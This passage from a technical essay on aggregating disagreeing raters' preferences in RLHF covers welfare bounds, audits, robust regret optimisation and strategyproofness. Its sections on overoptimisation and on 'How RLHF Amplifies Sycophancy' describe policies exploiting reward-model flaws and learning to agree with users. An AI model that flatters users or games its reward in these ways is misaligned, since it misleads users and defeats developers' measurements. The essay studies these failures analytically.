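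In a 2026 version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues report that the estimator also predicts preferences more accurately than the standard method on real human-feedback datasets. But these datasets do not record average utility, and the sign loss rewards predicting more choices correctly. In the 70/30 example, a model that ranks A above B predicts more choices correctly than one that ranks B above A.

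### Rates for other welfare functions

Tetenov reports that empirical welfare maximisation keeps the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$ for rank-dependent welfare functions if the weight on the worst-off people is bounded. The regret bound is proportional to this largest weight, which is 2 for Gini welfare and 1 for average utility. Giving the worst off more priority can therefore require more data, because the estimate depends more on fewer people.

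For multi-party RLHF, which keeps a record of the party behind each comparison, Zhong and colleagues prove a bound that applies directly to preference data. Let each of $M$ parties supply $n$ comparisons, and suppose their rewards depend on $d$ features through only $r$ shared traits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the welfare lost through limited data is at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

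The number $C^*$ is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of responses that the best policy would give. The bound has this form for average utility, Nash welfare and maximin. No method can do better than order $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$ in the worst case, so the bound's dependence on $n$ is the best possible.

The middle term shows the benefit of learning traits from all parties together. With 3,000 features, 5 traits, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is about 635, compared with about 3,000 for fitting each party separately. Ignoring constants, sharing traits cuts the comparisons needed from each party by almost four fifths. If the parties supply different amounts of data, $n$ is the smallest number from any party, so a small group with few comparisons can weaken the guarantee for everyone.

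The three welfare functions may differ in how easy they are to learn in practice, even though they have the same bound. Errors in different parties' rewards can partly cancel in an average, which the bound does not take into account. Under maximin, by contrast, one party whose reward is badly estimated can determine the policy. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, the policy trained for Nash welfare also came closer than a pooled policy to both the best average utility and the best minimum utility.

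They give a simple example of what pooling loses, however large the sample. Half of the population gets utilities of 1, ½ and 0 from responses A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, ½ and 1. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so random variation in the sample decides which one the pooled model ranks first. With labels showing which half each rater belongs to, Nash welfare and maximin both pick B, which gives everyone ½.

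When preferences form cycles, no reward function fits them, so Zhong and colleagues learn an approximate equilibrium policy, as in Nash learning. The largest margin by which any other policy can beat it also falls like $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which limits its use for language models.

Developers who set a floor under each group's utility must also estimate whether a policy respects it. Sun studies the same kind of problem for a government that must keep a programme within budget without knowing in advance what it will cost. Sun proves that no method can guarantee, uniformly over a broad range of populations, that it will both stay within the budget and do as well as the best affordable rule. One of Sun's two methods stays within the budget with high probability, and the other allows overspending when the benefits justify the cost.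 Applied to an expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the first method made eligibility stricter than the existing rules, and the second extended it to many more households. By analogy, developers would have to choose between leaving a safety margin above each floor and accepting that some group may fall below its floor.

### Errors that remain with unlimited data

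A policy can have close to zero sampling regret and still be badly wrong, because the bounds take the utility model, the population and the welfare function as given.

Suppose the developers infer gains from repeated choices and wrongly assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. In the earlier case, where minority raters are twice as careful, the developers infer an average gain of −0.2 instead of the true +0.25, and a larger sample only makes them more certain to choose B.

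Sampling the wrong mix of raters can cause similar harm. If minority members make up 15% of the raters but 30% of the users, the raters' average gain is +0.4 even when every gain is reported perfectly, so the developers choose A and lower the users' average utility by 0.2. Tetenov shows that reweighting the sample to match the target population changes only the constant in the regret bound. This correction works only if people with the same covariates have the same average gain in both populations. The mix would not matter if the policy could condition on each user's type, because the best response for each type does not depend on how common that type is.

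The bounds also measure loss only by the welfare function the developers chose. In the summary example, a method that learns to write only short summaries has no sampling regret under average utility, but it has a loss of 1 under maximin.

These errors can easily exceed the sampling error. With 971 raters reporting their gains in the 70/30 example, sampling regret is at most about 0.01, while the wrong noise assumption causes regret of 0.25 and the wrong mix of raters causes regret of 0.2. Developers with a sample that large would gain more from checking who the raters are and what their answers mean than from recruiting more raters.

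## Checking the trained policy and guarding against strategic raters

A wrong utility model, a skewed mix of raters or an unsuitable welfare function does not show up in the training statistics. Judging whether a policy does what its developers claim therefore requires evidence not used in training. The audit below applies ordinary programme evaluation to language models by analogy, and its numbers are illustrative.

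### Auditing the 70/30 chatbot

Suppose the developers say their chatbot maximises average utility. They fitted a pooled reward model, started from a model that gives A and B equally often, and trained it with τ = 0.1. The trained policy gives A 74% of the time.

The auditors first recompute welfare on raters they set aside before training. Setting aside some comparisons from every rater is not enough, because the reward model may have learned those raters' tastes from their other answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model must also generalise to new prompts and new responses, so the auditors should test on both. The auditors also need more than single choices from each person, such as repeated comparisons or stated amounts of money. The claim fails this check if average utility rises only for the training raters.

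The next step is to tabulate each group's utility and regret, along with their uncertainty. The table assumes 1,000 held-out raters, 700 from the majority and 300 from the minority, whose reported gains have a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Utilities are gains over always giving B, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Starting model | Trained policy | Always B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
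| Share of A | 50% | 74% | 0% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Average utility | −0.10 ± 0.06 | −0.15 ± 0.09 | 0 |
| Majority's utility | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0 |
| Minority's utility | −1.50 ± 0.11 | −2.22 ± 0.17 | 0 |
| Majority's regret | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.15 |
| Minority's regret | 1.50 ± 0.11 | 2.22 ± 0.17 | 0 |
| Average utility if the minority's losses count half | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0 |
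| Average utility if the minority is 20% of users | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |

Training raised the average score but lowered average utility, so the developers' claim is false. A win-rate test would not have revealed this, because held-out raters prefer the trained policy's response to the starting model's 50.6% of the time. A sample of 50 held-out raters would also have been too small to reveal it, because the estimated effect of always giving A would be −0.2 ± 0.55, which is compatible with a large gain.

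Group averages can hide members who do badly. A finer check could follow *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which plots each rater's welfare under every rule it compares.

The last two rows of the table vary the assumptions. Halving the minority's losses reverses the conclusion, whether because of a lower welfare weight or a different assumption about how noisy minority raters are. The conclusion also reverses if the minority is less than a quarter of users. An auditor should report these thresholds, because a conclusion that depends on them is only as reliable as the evidence for the weights, the utility scale and the population shares.

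Auditors can vary the mix of compared responses by reweighting the training data and refitting the reward model. Suppose the data also contain a response C that majority raters like as much as B and minority raters like 1.5 units less than B. If A and B are equally common, the pooled model ranks A above B only when C makes up less than 47% of the responses. When a modest change in the mix reverses a ranking, as it did for some of the Pew questions, the ranking depends heavily on how the developers sampled responses.

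### Why a good reward model can produce a bad policy

Suppose the developers now repair the reward model so that it correctly scores B above A by 0.2. If the starting model gives A 90% of the time and τ is 1, the trained policy still gives A 88% of the time. Developers who checked only the reward model would find nothing wrong.

Benchmarks mostly test reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they order correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield better language models. One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores B above A by 0.002 is as accurate as one that scores B higher by 0.2. But if the policy starts out equally likely to choose A or B and τ = 0.1, training raises B's share to only 50.5% with the first model, compared with 88%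 with the second.

The quality of the trained policy also depends on how well the reward model matches it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. Policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model had different base models or training prompts. With a different base model, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

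Average scores can also mislead about which answers training will favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers that agree with the user can have a lower average score than answers that disagree, yet win almost every comparison against them. For example, suppose every disagreeing answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score 3 and the other 5% score −100. Agreeing answers then win about 90% of comparisons, but their average score is −2.15. If the starting model agrees half the time and τ is 1, the trained policy agrees 95% of the time, because training removes the agreeing answers that score −100 and promotes the other agreeing answers. An auditor who saw only the averages would wrongly expect training to discourage agreement.

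Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates a policy on a few high-scoring responses even when the reward model rates many others nearly as highly. This amplifies majority views and makes responses less diverse. Auditors can detect the collapse by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

### Optimising against an estimated score

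A policy trained hard enough will find responses that the reward model overrates. The following example has three kinds of response.

| | Ordinary | Good | Overrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the starting model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True average utility | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The reward model correctly scores 99.9% of the starting model's outputs. As the developers weaken the drift penalty, the average score keeps rising, but true utility peaks and then collapses.

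| | Average score | True average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| τ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| τ = 0.25 | 2.92 | −1.89 |

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that found this pattern in language models. Gao and others trained policies to score well on one reward model and judged them by a stronger one, called the gold model. As training went on, the score from the first model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

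### Distributionally robust regret optimisation

Wang and colleagues respond by training the policy against a whole set of plausible reward functions. For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the estimated score of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability under the policy. A list of scores $s$ counts as plausible if its differences from $\hat r$ add up to at most δ. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\|s-\hat r\|_1\le\delta}\Big[\max_i s_i-\sum_i\pi_i s_i\Big].$$

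The bracket is the policy's regret if $s$ is the true list, compared with a policy that knew $s$ and gave the best response. This is ambiguity regret, with error in the reward model as the source of ambiguity. The more common approach, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the worst-case reward instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|s-\hat r\|_1\le\delta}\;\sum_i\pi_i s_i.$$

The two objectives behave very differently even with two responses. Suppose A scores higher by a gap $g$ that is smaller than δ. The true gap then lies between $g-\delta$ and $g+\delta$, and the rule $U/(U+L)$ from the section on ambiguity gives A with probability

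$$\frac12+\frac{g}{2\delta}.$$

With the pooled model's gap of 0.10 and δ = 0.2, this gives A 75%. Optimising worst-case reward gives A only 50%. The worst case lowers the score of whichever response the policy uses most, so the best policy is an even split, regardless of the evidence that A scores higher. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), which studies the regret objective for decisions in general, is also motivated by the concern that worst-case optimisation can be too conservative.

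With more responses, the regret objective divides probability among the top response and its close competitors and gives the rest none. For example, if δ is 0.5 and three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0, it gives them probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%. The worst-case reward objective gives them 50%, 50% and 0%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret objective attains at least as much true utility as worst-case reward if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if it gets the gaps wrong. In the 70/30 example, the ranking is wrong. Compared with always giving B, the regret objective lowers average utility by 0.15 and worst-case reward lowers it by 0.10. A larger δ moves the regret objective's policy towards an even split but never makes B the more common response. The method limits the harm from overrated responses, but it cannot correct a bad aggregation rule.

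A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm works with samples. It adds a bonus to sampled responses that score highly but have a low probability under the current policy. The allowance δ grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, because the reward model becomes less reliable with distance from that model. The rest of the algorithm follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard training algorithm.

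The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The training reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold score, measured as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold score | Training score at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
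| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Proximal policy optimisation, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The gain over GRPO is useful but modest. Each figure is the best point on a curve, so a developer could reach it only by knowing when to stop training. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to tune their method's settings, which developers can do only if they have one. The gold model is a single reward model, not a group of people, so a higher gold score is no evidence that any minority fares better.

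Developers can also refuse to release a policy that fails a statistical test. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) propose an algorithm that uses preference data to keep the chance of returning a policy worse than the initial one below a limit the developers choose. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models. The guarantee applies to performance under a single true reward function. When raters disagree, that function would have to be their average utility, which ordinary comparisons do not reveal.

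### How raters gain by exaggerating

The checks so far assume that raters answer honestly. Rawat notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A crowd worker paid per label probably has little reason to manipulate the results, but an organised group has more reason if it knows its answers will shape a widely used chatbot.

Suppose ten raters, seven from the majority and three from the minority, compare A and B many times. The developers infer each rater's gain from how consistently that person chooses, and pick the response with the higher total gain. If all the raters answer honestly, A's total relative to B is 7 − 9 = −2, so the developers pick B.

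An honest majority rater picks A 73% of the time. If one of the seven picks A 96% of the time instead, the developers infer a gain of about 3.2 for that rater. The total becomes 6 + 3.2 − 9 = +0.2, and they switch to A. The rater gains 1 unit and three people lose 3 each. If all seven coordinate, each needs to pick A only 79% of the time. The developers can't detect this from the data, because the seven raters' choices look like those of people who care a little more.

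The pooled model limits this kind of exaggeration, since nobody can do more than choose the same response every time. But ranking responses by Borda score encourages another kind. In the colour example, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If two of the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and green rises to 4, so blue wins.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods designed for disagreeing raters are also open to manipulation. In one of their examples, which we can read as a choice between writing styles, one rater values only detail and another only warmth. Response $a$ has half a unit of each quality, and response $b$ has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. With honest reports, $a$ has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. If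 the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the totals become 0.5 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, and that rater's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second rater gives both qualities a weight of one half.

They also prove that a single liar can destroy almost all welfare under a method that maximises average utility. The proof assumes that this person can claim a stake as large as everyone else's combined, so capping reported stakes would reduce the damage. Rescaling every rater's utilities to the same spread would reduce it further, but would erase real differences in stakes.

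### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters can yield as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare.

The proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. With three or more options, a strategyproof rule that picks a single winner must either follow one fixed voter or ignore all but two options. Suppose ten raters each value a different favourite at 1, the same compromise at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The compromise has a total utility of nearly 10, but a rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, which has a total of about 1. Lotteries over such rules do little better in the worst case.

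*Algorithmic Impact* finds more strategyproof rules by assuming that utilities are linear and that the system faces a series of separate choices between two options. Under these assumptions, a rule is strategyproof if it makes each choice by a vote that records only which option each rater prefers. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating because the rule ignores how strong their preferences are. One such rule, the random dictatorship, makes each choice as a randomly drawn rater would. Developers can build it into a single model, at least approximately.

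These rules do badly in the 70/30 example because they ignore stakes. A majority vote always picks A, and a random dictatorship picks it 70% of the time, as does the proportional rule. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a random dictatorship can attain an arbitrarily small share of the best average utility when a few people care intensely. The loss was limited in its four datasets of real choices. In the data on kidney allocation and food donations, people disagreed mostly about how much each factor matters, not about whether it should count for or against an option.

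The same paper proves that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when raters never make mistakes and the training questions match those in use. The colour example differs because the system picks one winner from three options, so a vote about red and green can affect whether blue wins. A language model choosing among many responses to a prompt looks more like the colour example.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

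Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that comes close to strategyproofness while aiming at average utility. It assumes that utilities are linear in $d$ known features of the response and that the developers know who made each comparison. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.)

1. Fit a separate vector of utility slopes to each rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each vector, containing the slopes that fit that rater's answers reasonably well.
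3. Take one vector from each region and find the median slope for each feature. Repeating this for every combination gives a set of possible median vectors.
4. Choose the policy whose utility is highest under the least favourable vector in this set.

The median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. If seven raters have a slope of 1 for bluntness and three have a slope of −3, the median is 1. It stays at 1 if a minority rater claims −300 or a majority rater claims 50.

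Honesty across several features also requires that the policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by making responses blunter without changing their length. In real text, features tend to move together. If the policy can adjust them independently and the slopes are known exactly, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a separate majority vote on every feature.

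With estimated slopes, a lie can still pay if it tips a median across zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

from lying, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, $k$ the number of raters and $C$ a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is small if the rater's comparisons cover every direction in which a policy could move. Good coverage near the best policy is not enough, because a lie could lead to a very different one. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons from each rater.

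The welfare lost is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling the raters means that each must answer about four times as many comparisons to keep it constant. With thousands of features, nobody could answer enough for a separate fit. The paper contains no experiments.

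The claim that the first term vanishes as more raters join seems wrong when preferences are lopsided. It depends on the median approaching the average, but in the 70/30 example the median slope stays at 1 and the average at −0.2 however many raters there are, so the algorithm always rewards bluntness. The result needs an assumption like the symmetry that the sign estimator relies on.

### Which welfare functions are most exposed

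The damage one rater can do depends on the largest weight the welfare function can give to one report. Suppose 1,000 raters report utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. One rater can move average utility by at most 0.001, Gini welfare by at most 0.002 and the average of the worst-off 10% by at most 0.01. Under maximin, one rater can move welfare across the whole scale, and can veto any response by reporting a utility of zero for it. Nash welfare allows the same veto, because a single zero makes the product zero. The functions that do most for the worst off are therefore the easiest for one person to exploit, unless the developers have independent evidence of who is badly off.

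Groups that coordinate are a different threat, and they can change the outcome under average utility when the choice is close. If the majority in the 70/30 example claims a gain of 1.3 instead of 1, the policy with the highest reported average switches from always giving B to always giving A. Under minimax group regret, the same claim raises A's share only from 25% to 30%, and under the α = 2 rule from 21% to 30%. Rules that mix responses reduce the effect of small exaggerations, but exaggerating more still gains the group something.

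The proportional method of Kim and colleagues gives a limited guarantee against misreporting by groups. If each group cares only about how often the policy gives its favourite response, each does best to name that favourite truthfully. A group can still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but Kim and colleagues bound this gain in equilibrium.

### Paying for honesty and testing for manipulation

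Developers can also use payments, which Rawat surveys. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, each rater pays for the harm their report causes to the others. In the panel of ten, when one rater switches the outcome to A, six of the others gain 1 unit each and three lose 3 each, a net harm of 3. That rater would pay 3 to gain 1, so honesty is the better choice. But the scheme needs payments in the same unit as utility, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical.

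Other schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, pay raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters. Developers should choose among these schemes carefully, because simply paying raters for agreeing with each other would give those in the minority a reason to hide the disagreement that developers need to measure.

Auditors can test any aggregation method by simulating lies. They change one person's or group's reports, rerun the aggregation and calculate how much the liars gain, measured by their true utilities. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review auction research that uses the largest such gain to measure the incentive to lie. They warn that a weak search can miss the most profitable lie and make a mechanism look safer than it is. In the 70/30 example, a search that let the majority exaggerate by up to 20% would find no profitable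 lie under average utility, but a 30% exaggeration would gain every majority member a full unit.
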